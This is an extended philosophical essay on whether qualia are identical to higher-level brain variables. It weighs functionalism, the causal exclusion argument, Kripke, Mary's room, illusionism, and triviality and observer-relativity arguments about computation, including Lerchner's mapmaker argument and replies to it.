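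More specifically, Bennett proposes that qualia are "tapestries of valence". Valence is the positive or negative character of a state, which in a single cell is little more than attraction or repulsion. As cells combine into organs and organisms, these simple responses combine into patterns that classify the objects and properties that cause them. On this account, red would have valence from the start, rather than being a neutral label to which the brain later attached a value. Bennett argues that such patterns emerge because they help organisms adapt, and that felt experience begins when a system can represent itself as the cause of its own actions.

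Bennett tested his ideas about adaptation experimentally. Systems that chose the weakest constraints consistent with their task generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of systems that chose the simplest ones. These experiments test learning, so they could succeed even if qualia were something other than what he proposes. A more direct test would look for two experiences that people can easily tell apart but whose patterns of attraction and repulsion are the same throughout the body. Two neutral shades of grey are candidates, although a defender of the theory could always propose that the difference in valence was too small to detect.

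*On human consciousness* (Grindrod, 2018) begins with small groups of neurons in which every neuron can influence every other. In simulations, such a group could settle into several competing firing patterns, and the number of patterns grew only about as fast as the logarithm of the group's size. Grindrod concludes that an efficient brain should have many small groups instead of a few large ones. Each group would act as a simple decision-maker, and its winning pattern would determine where the signal goes next.

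Layers of these groups could recognise increasingly abstract things. In Grindrod's example, the brain first recognises a candle, hair and a burning smell, then the event of hair catching fire, then the story of an accident to a choirboy, and finally an emergency. A feeling such as threat can depend on several layers at once, including a flame, an event and a whole story, so Grindrod represents each feeling as a set of perceived elements drawn from any of the layers. Ten elements allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such sets, so there are far more possible feelings than perceived elements.

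He compares feelings to latent variables, unobserved quantities that a statistical model uses to explain or predict observed data. A latent variable for threat could switch an animal from feeding to fleeing without the animal having to consider every combination of sights and sounds. It could also bias what the animal perceives next. This is a plausible account of what feelings are for, and it fits the idea that they are higher-level variables with effects of their own.

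Grindrod's model is less successful at explaining why these variables are felt. He argues that creatures without feelings, which philosophers call zombies, would think slowly because they would lack these shortcuts. But he also defines zombies as physically identical to humans, so they would have the same groups of neurons and the same shortcuts. He leaves it to critics to find a feature of experience that his model cannot represent. Even if nobody finds one, that would show only that the model can represent feelings, which a sufficiently detailed written description might also do.

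### Identity or correspondence

These proposals also differ in how closely they tie experience to the variables they describe.

| Proposal | What selects the level | Relation to experience |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | The states that cause talk about qualia | Identity |
| Self-model | What the self-model represents | Identity for consciousness; less clear for a single quale |
| Information closure | Closure at a coarse scale, with information about the world | Identifies the conscious process; its state corresponds to the content |
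| Integrated information | The highest φₛ | Identity, or correspondence in a weaker version |
| Bennett | The patterns of valence that help a system adapt | Identity with the patterns; the abstraction layer is an analogy |
| Grindrod | The combinations of perceived elements that evoke a feeling | Shifts between equivalence and a similar role |

The weaker version of IIT still holds that measures of integration should correspond to properties of consciousness, but does not claim that an experience is a Φ-structure. Researchers can use it to study anaesthesia, for example, without accepting what the full theory implies about computers. Grindrod calls mental elements "equivalent" to latent variables, but elsewhere writes that feelings "might play the same role". The second claim is much weaker, because two things can play the same role without being the same thing.

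McDermott is harder to classify. He states that real consciousness and the kind a self-model produces are the same thing, but he denies that the data structures in the brain have qualities such as greenness. He says they support a belief in the quality, and he compares the relation to that between a book and a character in it. Nobody, he notes, expects a book about Godzilla to be taller than a building. On this account, a variable V in the self-model would be part of the description in which the quale appears, not the quale itself.

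## Arguments for and against identity

Philosophers who think that a quale is a brain state often compare qualia to temperature. Temperature turned out to be the average energy of molecular motion, and they expect the way red looks to turn out to be a value of some variable. Whether the comparison is fair depends on why physicists identify temperature with molecular energy, instead of just saying that the two rise and fall together.

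### Temperature and molecular motion

Long before anyone could measure molecules, people knew temperature by its effects. Hot things warm cold things, mercury expands when heated, and gas in a sealed bottle presses harder on the walls as it warms up. Experiments on thin gases led to a law which, for N atoms and in modern notation, is

pressure × volume = NkT

Mechanics gives a second equation for the same quantity. Suppose a cubic box with sides of length L contains N atoms of mass m, and let u be the speed at which one atom approaches a particular wall. When the atom bounces back, its momentum changes by 2mu. It hits the same wall again after a time of 2L/u, so on average it pushes on the wall with a force of mu²/L. Adding up the atoms and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure. The atoms move equally in all three directions, so the average of u² is a third of the average of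 v², where v is an atom's full speed. The result is

pressure × volume = (2/3)N × average of ½mv²

The two equations agree if the average of ½mv² is (3/2)kT. The same theory explains why a hot gas warms a cold one. Collisions pass energy, on average, from the gas with more energy per atom to the gas with less, until the averages are equal. The speed of sound in helium tracks the temperature just as closely, but it doesn't explain why the warming happens or why it stops. Molecular energy accounts for all the known effects of temperature, so if temperature were a second quantity that merely accompanied it, that quantity would explain nothing more.

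In *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, Ned Block quotes a short version of this reasoning from Frank Jackson. Temperature in gases is whatever plays the temperature role in gases. Average molecular kinetic energy plays that role. Therefore, temperature in gases is average molecular kinetic energy. The first premise comes from what people mean by "temperature" and the second from experiment. Jaegwon Kim described reduction similarly. To reduce genes to molecules, biologists define a gene by its job of encoding and transmitting genetic information, discover that DNA does this job, and explain how.

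The words "in gases" matter because the formula fails for a crystal near absolute zero. Physicists have a more general definition of temperature that covers such cases. Similarly, someone who identifies the look of red with V in human brains does not have to claim that an octopus would need V to have the same experience.

But Block sees a problem with this flexibility. If a human and an octopus feel the same kind of pain, a physicalist has to find a physical similarity that makes their pains alike. It is not enough that each animal has some state that plays the role of pain. Phenobarbital and diazepam both put people to sleep, but "having some chemical property that causes sleep" is not itself a chemical property that the two drugs share.

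Physicists can define the temperature of helium or neon by the average kinetic energy of its atoms, without mentioning thermometers or warmth. At 300 kelvin, this average is 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules in both gases. For V to explain why people report red, researchers would likewise have to define it as a particular coarse-graining of physical activity. Defining it as "whatever makes people report red" would not explain the reports, just as saying that sleeping pills have a sleep-inducing power does not explain how they work.

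### Simplicity

Suppose experiments showed that V has the value "red" exactly when a person sees red. If the experience and V having that value are not the same thing, an additional law of nature must connect them. In a 1959 paper that made the identity view popular, J. J. C. Smart found it hard to believe that a basic law could have this form. The basic laws known to physics concern simple things like particles and fields, but this one would connect a sensation to an arrangement of perhaps billions of neurons.

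Simplicity alone cannot establish an identity. Treating temperature and the speed of sound as the same thing would also be simpler, but they are different. The argument from simplicity works only if the variable V can account for everything people know about the experience, as molecular energy can for temperature. The main objections to identity are that V cannot do this.

### Kim's exclusion argument

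Causation gives a stronger reason to favour identity. An example in Block's paper, which he credits to Fred Dretske and Ernest Sosa, introduces the problem. An opera singer's aria shatters a glass. Her words have a volume, a frequency and a meaning, but only the volume and frequency break the glass. When someone burns a finger and pulls it away, the felt quality of the pain might be as irrelevant to the movement as the meaning of the aria is to the glass. Kim argued that it would be, unless pain is identical with something physical:

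1. The pain causes the hand to move.
2. The movement has a sufficient physical cause, a pattern of activity in the nervous system.
3. The pain is not identical with that physical cause.
4. No event has more than one sufficient cause, unless it is overdetermined.
5. The movement is not overdetermined, as a death would be if two bullets, each fatal on its own, struck at the same moment.
6. Therefore, the pain does not cause the hand to move.

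The conclusion contradicts the first statement, so one of the others must be false. The second follows from the causal closure of the physical, the assumption that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. This assumption concerns the whole physical world, unlike the closure of a single macro variable. The fourth is Kim's exclusion principle. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* criticizes him for relying on it repeatedly without giving a precise account of overdetermination.

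Kim's remedy was to give up the third statement wherever possible, by defining mental states by their causal roles and finding the physical states that play those roles. He thought this would work for beliefs and desires but not for qualia. In a 2005 book he accepted that qualia may have no effects, but he thought the similarities and differences between them could be defined functionally. On his view, what people do could therefore be influenced by the structure of the colour space but not by the look of red itself.

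Identifying pain with V does not immediately solve the problem. Many patterns of firing can give V the same value, so V is not identical with the particular pattern that moved the hand. The exclusion principle would then seem to rule out V as a cause, along with temperature and every other macro variable. It would also rule out the firing of a neuron, because the motion of ions would already account for its effects. Kim denied that his argument had this consequence, but many of his critics take the consequence as a sign that the principle is wrong.

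### Higher-level variables as causes

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes several responses to the exclusion argument. Some philosophers revise the argument's assumptions about events and properties, and others revise those about causation. Two proposals of the second kind are directly relevant to macro variables.

Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including everything that made the difference and nothing else. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at any shade of red, so the better explanation is that it pecked because the triangle was red. Red and scarlet do not compete as causes, since being scarlet is one way of being red.

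The four-neuron Hopfield network gives a similar result. Its overlap with the stored pattern determines its chance of reaching that pattern at the next step, and specifying the microstate does not change that chance. The overlap is therefore the proportional cause, and the microstate is one way of having that overlap.

On James Woodward's account, one variable causes another, roughly, if some intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is supposed to leave other possible causes alone, but nobody can change V without changing neurons. Michael Baumgartner and others argued that, on Woodward's original definitions, this would prevent V from being a cause. Woodward answered that an experimenter has to hold other causes fixed only if that is possible. Warming a bottle of gas changes the motion of its atoms, but this does not confound the experiment, because changing that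 motion is part of what warming the gas is.

Woodward's approach favours V only if the effect of setting V also depends little on how the experimenter sets it. Total cholesterol does not meet this condition, because raising it through one kind of particle in the blood increases the risk of heart disease, while raising it through another does not. Raising the total therefore has no definite effect. A closed variable meets the condition for effects on its own future values. Interchange interventions in artificial networks test something similar, because they set the same variable in many different ways.

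In *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, Raatikainen (2018) goes further and argues that the exclusion argument and its premises do not fit well with any systematic theory of causation. If he is right, Kim has not shown that V is powerless.

This rescues the causal role of V, and of the quale if the quale is V. If the quale is distinct from V but follows from it as necessarily as a triangle's being red follows from its being scarlet, Yablo's reply may cover the quale too. If only a law of nature connects them, as Chalmers holds, Yablo's reply would not apply, because the quale would be something further that V produces, and V's having the value "red" would not be a way of having it. Woodward's exemption would not apply either, because it would be possible in principle, though not under the actual laws, to remove the quale and leave V as it was. If the physical world is causally closed,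 the hand would still move without the quale. Identity therefore has an advantage over a lawful connection, but only for people unwilling to accept that the felt quality of pain has no effect on what they do.

### Kripke on pain and heat

Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that the comparison with heat actually counts against identity. Joseph Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, sets out the argument, using C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, to stand for whichever brain state the materialist chooses:

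1. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, then it is impossible for either to exist without the other.
2. It seems possible to have pain without the firing of C-fibres, and the firing without the pain.
3. Nothing explains this appearance away.
4. Therefore, pain is not the firing of C-fibres.

The first premise comes from Kripke's theory of names. If two names refer to the same thing, they refer to it in every possible situation, so the identity could not have been false. Heat is molecular motion, for example, so heat could not have existed without molecular motion. People who think they can imagine this are imagining something else that makes them feel warm and makes mercury expand. They can make this mistake because heat and the feeling of heat can each occur without the other. Kripke thought that no such explanation is available for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain.

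Replacing C-fibres with a higher-level variable does not avoid the problem. Levine cites an example of Block's in which the whole population of China acts out the functional description of a mind in pain. It seems possible that nobody would feel that pain. If so, the argument about C-fibres also applies to the functional state.

The best reply to Kripke's argument is that something can seem possible without being possible. David Gerard, a commenter on LessWrong, made this point about a related argument, using the open mathematical question of whether every problem whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve. Both answers seem possible, but one is as impossible as 2 + 2 = 5. This reply weakens Kripke's argument but does not explain why pain is a special case. Heat without motion stopped seeming possible once people learned about molecules, and a proof would presumably do the same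 for the wrong answer to the mathematical question, but pain without C-fibre activity still seems possible after we learn more about C-fibres.

Levine therefore does not think that Kripke has refuted materialism. In his later *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, he separates the charge that a physical theory omits something real from the charge that it fails to explain something, and argues that only the second has been shown. The firing of C-fibres explains how damage to the skin makes a person withdraw and avoid the cause in future, but not why being in that state feels the way it does rather than some other way. Levine called this the explanatory gap.

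Levine doubts that the connection is simply a basic fact. The strength of gravity depends on a constant that no known law explains, and people generally accept this, but gravity is fundamental. Consciousness occurs only in highly organised systems, and he thinks it would be odd for unexplained facts to first appear at that level. He admits that he has no general theory of when a demand for explanation is reasonable.

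Levine also argues that if there is a gap, nobody could know exactly which identity is true. He imagines aliens who behave as humans do but have hydraulic nervous systems, with "D-valves" that open when human C-fibres would fire. Pain might be the firing of C-fibres, or the broader state of having either firing C-fibres or open D-valves. All the evidence from humans fits both. The same difficulty would affect V whenever a slightly coarser or finer variable fitted the same reports.

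### What Mary learns

In a thought experiment that Jackson published in 1982, a scientist named Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, which would include everything about V. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson's premises were that she already knew all the physical facts and that she now learns something, namely what it is like to see red. He concluded that not every fact is physical. (He later changed his mind and became a physicalist.)

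Physicalists most often reply that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Someone can know all about Mark Twain and still learn something on hearing that Samuel Clemens was a novelist. Similarly, Mary may already have known that tomatoes set people's V to "red", and now she knows the same fact as tomatoes looking like *this*. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers discusses the phenomenal concept strategy, a name he takes from Daniel Stoljar. Its supporters say the gap is between physical and phenomenal concepts rather than between two sorts of thing. They hope to explain in physical terms why people would have concepts that make there seem to be two sorts of thing.

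In one version, people form the concept of how red looks by using the experience itself, much as someone can describe a sound by making it. Mary couldn't form the concept in her room because her own V had never had the value "red", and knowing everything about that state didn't put her in it. Similarly, one program could store a complete description of a second program, including the fact that the second program's variable x is 7, without any variable of its own ever playing the part that x plays.

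This explains why Mary lacked the experience, but it's less clear why she couldn't work out what the experience would be like. Chalmers raises a dilemma for any special feature of phenomenal concepts that is supposed to explain this. He considers a zombie, which is physically identical to a person but has no experience. If we can conceive of the zombie without the feature, then physical facts don't explain the feature, and there is a new gap. If we can't, then the zombie has the feature but, he argues, lacks the knowledge of experience that people have, so the feature doesn't explain that knowledge.

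Supporters of the strategy can answer that the second half assumes what it needs to show. The zombie would hold all the same beliefs in the same words and be just as puzzled by them. Only someone who already thinks that people know about something non-physical has reason to say that the zombie knows less. The strategy is therefore a good defence for people who have other reasons to accept identity, but it gives no reason of its own to accept it.

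### Structure and dynamics

Chalmers has a more general argument that does not depend on any particular thought experiment:

1. Physical descriptions concern only structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged and how the arrangement changes.
2. Facts about structure and dynamics imply only further facts about structure and dynamics.
3. Facts about what experiences are like are not just facts about structure and dynamics.
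4. Therefore, physical descriptions do not imply the facts about what experiences are like.

The argument that structure and dynamics entail only more structure and dynamics, and therefore not experience, also applies to macro variables. A coarse-graining groups arrangements of a system's parts, and a law for a macro variable describes how the system moves between groups. The derivation of the gas law is consistent with this argument, because it starts with moving atoms and ends with a force on a wall, which is also structure and dynamics, and doesn't derive the feeling of warmth.

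Structuralists about qualia deny the third premise because they think the look of red consists of its relations to other looks. Other physicalists accept the conclusion but deny that it matters. Chalmers and Jackson (2001) hold in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* that a successful reduction must make the higher-level facts deducible from the microphysical ones without further experiments. Block and Stalnaker (1999) had denied this in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*.

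Mechanics gives the pressure of a gas in terms of average molecular energy, and the derivation never uses the word "temperature". Chalmers and Jackson disagree with Block and Stalnaker about what connects energy with temperature. Chalmers and Jackson think understanding the word is enough, because a person who understands it and has a complete description of the world could work out which quantity it refers to. Block and Stalnaker think the connection is an identity that scientists adopt because the resulting theory is simpler and explains more.

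On the second view, an identity needs evidence but has no further explanation. We can ask how anyone knows that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, or why he used two names, but it makes no sense to ask why Twain was Clemens and not somebody else. If the look of red is a value of V, asking why that value comes with that look is the same kind of mistake. David Papineau similarly argues in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap* that the impression of a gap comes only from an intuitive conviction that the mind is separate from the brain. This would explain why many convinced materialists feel the gap too, since intuitions can persist in people who reject them. But people would also feel a gap if there were one, so Papineau's diagnosis relies on independent evidence for materialism.

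Block and Stalnaker's reply protects the identity claim from being refuted by a failed derivation, but the evidence for the claim must then come from what it explains. In this respect it compares less well with the identification of temperature with molecular energy, which allowed physicists to explain facts that people had already noticed about heat. V might explain how people sort, remember and talk about colours, but it would do so whether or not it was identical with the quale. The identity also explains why V and the quale always occur together and how the quale can have effects. These are advantages, but they will not help someone who doubts that V accounts for the look of red to understand how it could.

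### Porter's argument from colour

In the LessWrong post *Does functionalism imply dualism?* (2012), Mitchell Porter applies a similar objection to coarse-grained states. He argues that colours exist, at least in experience, but that particles with only positions are not coloured, and rearranging them does not make them so. A coarse-grained computational state is a way of grouping such arrangements, so Porter concludes that no such state is an experience of colour, however closely its structure matches one. In his words, "colors exist in reality, they don't exist in theory". He thinks that functionalists who believe in colour experience are therefore dualists without realising it, because they associate the experience with a physical state and then mistake the association for identity.

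His example of a match in structure is two systems that each alternate between two states. The Earth moves closer to the Sun and then further away, and Porter repeatedly joined and left the forum. The orbit and the habit have the same simple structure, but nobody would say they are the same thing.

Two commenters replied that Porter had confused an experience of green with something that is green. One of them quoted Smart, who had answered this objection in 1959. Smart argued that a person who sees a yellowish-orange after-image has an experience of yellowish-orange, but the experience itself is not that colour, so it doesn't matter that a surgeon would find nothing yellowish-orange in the person's brain.

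Porter responded in *One last roll of the dice* that if the experience isn't green, then nothing is, because light is green only in the sense that it causes people to see green. He also rejected the suggestion that green belongs to the surfaces of objects, because people see colours in dreams.

Smart's reply does defeat the inference from "nothing in the brain is green" to "nothing in the brain is an experience of green". By the same reasoning, an experience of a loud noise would have to be loud. A question remains about why a certain brain state should be an experience with that particular look, but this is Levine's gap again. Another commenter, Manfred, asked whether bridges fail to exist because atoms have no little labels saying "bridge". Porter's best answer would be that a bridge's shape and strength follow from its atoms in a way that the look of green does not. That answer depends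 on Chalmers's claim that structure and dynamics imply only more of the same, so Porter's argument is a vivid application of Chalmers's and not an independent one. (His separate argument from the fuzzy boundaries of coarse-grained states comes up in the next section.)

A commenter called APMason objected that every theory, including any that Porter might prefer, has to explain how consciousness arises. Porter replied that theories differ in how badly they fail, since dualism at least includes something green, while a theory of colourless particles does not. He wanted a new physics, perhaps based on quantum entanglement in the brain, whose basic entities would include conscious states with their colours. This would give colour a place in the theory, but it would not explain green any more than a law connecting V with green would.

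### Illusionism

*A Role for Qualia* summarises the difficulty in three statements that cannot all be true: the mental is functional, qualia are mental, and qualia are not functional. Supporters of the identity claim reject the third if they define V by its function, and dualists reject the first. Illusionists hold that nothing has the non-functional felt quality that the third statement attributes to qualia, so there is nothing for V to be identical with. They then have to explain why people are so sure that they have such qualities.

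Illusionists have a direct answer to each objection. Kripke assumed that there is no difference between how pain seems and how it is. Illusionists reply that introspection can misrepresent a brain state, just as vision can misrepresent a straight stick in water as bent. They can say that Mary acquires a new way of representing her own states, which convinces her that she has discovered an extra property. And they need to derive only beliefs and reports from the brain's structure and dynamics, which Chalmers agrees is possible.

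The main argument for illusionism concerns what causes people to make claims about their experience. If the physical world is causally closed, a neuroscientist could in principle explain every word a person says about the look of red in purely physical terms. The person would therefore say the same words whether or not anything non-physical existed. Porter accepted a version of this in the discussion of his post, agreeing that an accurate simulation of a conscious brain would claim to be conscious even if it were not. Someone who believes this needs a reason to think that their own claims are more trustworthy than the simulation's. Dualists usually answer that people know their experiences directly, by having them, rather than inferring them from what they say, but the simulation would give the same answer.

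The argument does not count against the view that the quale is identical to V. On that view, the quale is one of the causes of what the person says, and the neural explanation includes it under another name.

The most common objection to illusionism is that an illusion is itself an experience. If it seems to someone that they are in pain, then they are in pain. Illusionists answer that "seeming" here means only that the brain represents something as true. A chess program can represent its queen as under attack when it isn't, without having to feel anything. This avoids the contradiction, but it is hard to believe while in pain. Illusionists also still need to explain how the brain produces the conviction that we have qualia, as McDermott tried to do with his self-model.

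### Where the program analogy helps and where it fails

The machine code for c = a + b does not contain the letter c, but anyone who knows what each instruction does can work out how c depends on a and b. For example, they can work out that raising a by 1 raises c by 1.

A variable in a computer program can exist even though a description of the transistors doesn't mention it, and it can affect what happens next even though transistors carry out every step. Similarly, the lack of a neuron labeled "red" doesn't rule out that the experience of red is a variable in a higher-level description of the brain.

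The objections to identity begin where the analogy between qualia and c fails. Once we know what sets c and what c affects, we have explained its whole role in the computation. Nobody can coherently imagine two computers with the same circuits, instructions and memory, only one of which runs a program that adds a and b, but many people think they can imagine two identical brains, only one of which belongs to someone with experiences. Chalmers agrees that much of biology and psychology resembles the case of c, but he denies that experience does. In a passage that Block quotes, he says that an account of how an organism produces another organism explains reproduction completely, because that is all reproduction means.

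So a functionalist cannot use the program to show that experience follows from neural activity, because the two sides disagree about whether experience resembles c in the relevant way. In *Big Picture Part Five*, the physicist Sean Carroll reproduces a short dialogue he wrote about this disagreement. One speaker says that talking about experiences, like talking about temperature, is a useful way to describe the collective behaviour of atoms. The other says that atoms without feelings will never add up to something with feelings, and they end by contradicting each other. Carroll suspects that the problem will gradually fade as people learn more about the brain. Other puzzles have faded this way, but those puzzles, such as how living things grow and reproduce, were about what systems do.

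### What strong emergence would add

Even if experience cannot be derived from anything like a program or from the neurons that run it, additional laws of nature could still make it arise from the brain. For example, there could be a law that someone sees red whenever V has the value "red" in a working brain. Experience would then be strongly emergent. On this view, the intuitions about pain and about Mary are correct, and nobody has closed the gap because no derivation exists.

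The laws connecting V with colours would be quite peculiar, because they would have to pick out V from all the other quantities that someone could compute from the same neurons, and they would apply only to a tiny fraction of the matter in the universe. This is Smart's complaint about simplicity. Chalmers can reply that a single rule, rather than a long list of separate pairings, might connect the whole space of V's values with the whole space of colours, although nobody has stated one.

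The other drawbacks depend on whether the new qualities have physical effects. If they do, physics is wrong about some particles in the brain, which would at least be testable. Carroll argues that the relevant laws are so well established that there should be an enormous presumption against changing them to explain something as complicated and poorly understood as consciousness. Physicists have not checked those laws particle by particle inside a living brain, so his argument depends on particles behaving there as they do elsewhere, though nothing known about neurons suggests otherwise.

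If the qualities have no effects, physics can stay as it is, but the look of red then plays no part in what people say about it. No experiment could detect the new laws either, as Kleiner and Hartmann (2021) argue in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*. Researchers have to store or transmit their results, whether these are brain scans or a participant's answers. A hard disk stores results as the directions in which tiny regions are magnetised, so two copies of a disk can hold different data only if some of those regions differ. The data therefore depend only on physical events. Two theories of consciousness that leave the physical account of the world unchanged agree about those events, and therefore about every possible result.

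Kleiner and Hartmann conclude that the closure of the physical is unscientific, because no experiment could distinguish between any two theories that respect it. This conclusion is too strong for research in general. Most theories of consciousness include claims about what neurons do, such as whether activity spreads suddenly when a person becomes aware of something, and scientists do not yet know whether these claims are true. By Kleiner and Hartmann's definition, a theory that includes a false claim of this kind conflicts with the true physical account, and an experiment can expose the error.

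Their result does apply to theories that agree about all the physical facts and disagree only about how those facts relate to experience. Three theories can be of this kind: that the quale is identical to V, that a law attaches to V a quale that has no effects, and the illusionist view that there is only V and no quale. Recordings could show that all three use the wrong variable, but they could not favour one over the others. To choose between them, people have to weigh the simplicity of identity against the difficulty of seeing how it could be true, and decide whether a quale that has no effects, or no quale at all, is easier to accept.

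## Which level counts, and whether levels need an observer

A brain has a lattice of closed levels, but a person looking at a tomato seems to have one experience. Anyone who identifies that experience with V has to explain why it is V rather than one of the other variables. The explanation can't depend on who is describing the brain, because a burn hurts even if nobody decides how to group the neurons involved.

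Several philosophers argue that computational descriptions always depend on somebody's choices. If they are right, a quale can't be a variable in a program, because the brain has no program until someone interprets the brain as running one.

### A clock that runs every program

Hilary Putnam helped launch functionalism but later turned against it. In 1988 he argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every program of a certain simple kind. John Searle similarly claimed that the molecules in the wall behind him must be moving in some pattern that matches the word processor WordStar.

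A lamp with a push button is enough to show how such arguments work. Its program has two states, off and on. Pressing the button switches the state, and otherwise the state stays the same. Suppose that someone presses the button in the first minute, leaves it alone in the second, and presses it again in the third:

| Time | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button in the last minute | – | pressed | not pressed | pressed |
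| State of the program | off | on | on | off |

If 12:00 and 12:03 on a wall clock mean "off", and 12:01 and 12:02 mean "on", the clock also goes through off, on, on, off, so under this mapping it has run the lamp's program. With a different mapping, it would have run a different program. If running the right program were enough for experience, the clock would have every experience there is.

David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a program also specifies what would happen in cases that never occur. The lamp can start in either of two states, and in each of the three minutes someone either presses the button or doesn't, which makes 2 × 2³ = 16 possible runs. The mapping matches only one of them. If nobody had pressed the button in the first minute, the lamp would have stayed off, but the clock would still have reached 12:01, which the mapping pairs with "on".

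This reply needs strengthening, as Chalmers recognised, because a device that only records its inputs can pass the test. Suppose a machine prints a mark on a paper tape whenever someone presses the button. If the lamp starts off, an even number of marks can mean "off" and an odd number "on", and the tape will give the lamp's state correctly however many times someone presses the button. Chalmers therefore also required that each variable of a program correspond to its own part of the machine, and that these parts affect one another as the program specifies. A tape would fail this requirement for any program with several interacting variables. Even in the case of the lamp, nothing in the recorder depends on whether the number of marks is odd or even, whereas the lamp's state determines whether the bulb glows.

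In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel (2024) argues that even if every system implements every program, implementation need not be trivial, because people ascribe computations relative to a way of regarding the system, which the context supplies. This account may be enough for computer science, but it doesn't help with qualia, because whether someone is in pain can't depend on how other people regard them.

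### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, draws a stronger conclusion than Putnam did. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, though the paper presents his own views. He argues that computation can't produce consciousness because there is no computation without a conscious being:

1. A machine implements a computation if some mapping f keeps the two in step. If the machine goes from physical state p to p′, and f turns p into the abstract state A, then f must turn p′ into the abstract state that the program's rules require after A.
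2. The abstract states are concepts, such as "red" or "3 o'clock". A creature forms a concept by extracting what many of its experiences have in common, so only a creature with experiences can have concepts.
3. Nothing in the machine fixes f. A circuit does settle into stable voltages by itself, which Lerchner calls discretization. But someone has to assign those voltages to a finite set of symbols, which he calls alphabetization.
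4. So a computation exists only if a conscious "mapmaker" supplies f.
5. Computation therefore comes after consciousness and cannot be its source.

To support the third step, Lerchner describes a device that passes through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the mapping, the series could represent a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of share prices, and nothing in the voltages determines which. An analog clock is just moving metal until someone decides that a certain angle means 3 o'clock. He thinks the same is true of artificial neural networks, because the numbers inside them are also symbols in a format that engineers chose.

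He then distinguishes simulation, which manipulates symbols so that they track a process, from instantiation, which reproduces the physical process itself. A chip that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose, and Lerchner thinks a chip that simulates pain produces no pain. Its logic gates switch because a voltage crosses a threshold, and they would switch in the same way if the symbols stood for nothing. He thinks adding cameras and robot arms would not change this, just as connecting a weather model to live sensors doesn't turn it into weather. He allows that an artificial system might be conscious, but only because of its physical constitution, not its program.

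### Labels and causes

Much of this argument depends on what Lerchner means by a concept. If having the concept "red" requires having seen red, then the experience must come before the concept. But functionalists claim that experience arises from states that affect one another in the right way, whether or not anybody has a concept of those states.

Ma and Kanai (2026) develop this reply in detail in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. They agree that labels depend on an observer, and that a theory which locates experience in the labels must be wrong. But whether a high voltage opens the next gate does not depend on the convention of calling it "1". A single series of voltages can stand for a melody or for share prices, but a mechanism is a whole range of possible series, which experimenters can discover by intervening.

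Ma and Kanai require that any property relevant to consciousness stay the same when an observer relabels the system's variables. For example, suppose a gate's output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. The gate computes AND if high means 1, and OR if high means 0, since the output is then 0 only when both inputs are 0. The relation between the voltages is the same under either labelling, so by this requirement only that relation could matter to experience. Ma and Kanai also require that the system's variables constrain one another, and that interventions reveal this.

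Lerchner emphasises that a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event that makes no difference to the computation. He infers that the computation depends on the mapmaker's rules and not on the physics. But physics determines whether the extra 0.1 volts affects the next gate, and if it doesn't, a description that leaves it out is accurate. Every macro variable leaves out differences like this. Lerchner accepts that wetness emerges from water molecules without a mapmaker, so he needs a reason to treat stable voltages differently. He could say that they aren't symbols until someone gives them a meaning. A functionalist could then drop the word "computation" and still hold that experience consists in how the stable states affect one another.

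The comparison with photosynthesis is also inconclusive, because simulating some processes reproduces them. A simulated pocket calculator, for example, really adds. Functionalists think experience is more like addition than like making glucose, and the photosynthesis example doesn't show that they are wrong. The point about logic gates applies to neurons too, since an ion channel opens because of a voltage and not because anything hurts. Lerchner would answer that in a brain the pain is part of the physical activity. But a functionalist who identifies pain with a higher-level physical state can give the same answer, if higher-level states can be causes.

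Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, side with Lerchner and reject the appeal to mechanisms. They argue that someone still has to decide which states to distinguish, where the system ends, and how to match its parts to a model, and that the physical facts alone do not settle these choices. They think consciousness depends on metabolism and self-organisation. But biologists also have to decide where an organism ends and which reactions belong to its metabolism. If the organism's own activity can make those decisions right or wrong, a circuit's activity can presumably do the same for decisions about its states.

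A more general version of the objection has the same weakness. In *Models, maps and metaphors*, Erden builds on her earlier defence of Searle, which drew on Kant and assumed that applying any concept to an object is relative to an observer. If that is right, it applies to "neuron" and "metabolism" as much as to "computation", so it gives no special reason to exclude computation.

Bishop also uses an argument called "Dancing with Pixies" against Chalmers's reply to Putnam. Suppose that a conscious robot runs for one minute, and that engineers know exactly which inputs it will receive. They could remove a branch of its program that it won't use, and the robot would still go through the same states. They could repeat this until only a fixed sequence of states was left, much like the clock's. Bishop finds it implausible that the robot's experience would disappear along the way, since what actually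 happens stays the same. Functionalists can answer that what a system would do with other inputs is a real physical fact about it, just as a bridge can be too weak for lorries even if no lorry ever crosses it. This is true, but it doesn't explain why what the robot would do with other inputs should affect what it experiences now. Integrated information theory faces the same difficulty with silent neurons.

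### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett gave a different account of when a higher level exists in "Real Patterns" (1991). One of his examples is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, with ten black dots followed by ten white ones and so on. Listing every dot would take 900 bits, but a short phrase describes the whole picture. If someone then changes some of the dots at random, the description also has to list the exceptions, which takes more bits the more dots have changed:

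| Proportion of dots changed | Approximate bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

Dennett held that a pattern in data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. In his example of striped images with added noise, no shorter description exists at 50% noise, so the stripes are gone. When a shorter description does exist, it exists whether or not anyone notices the pattern.

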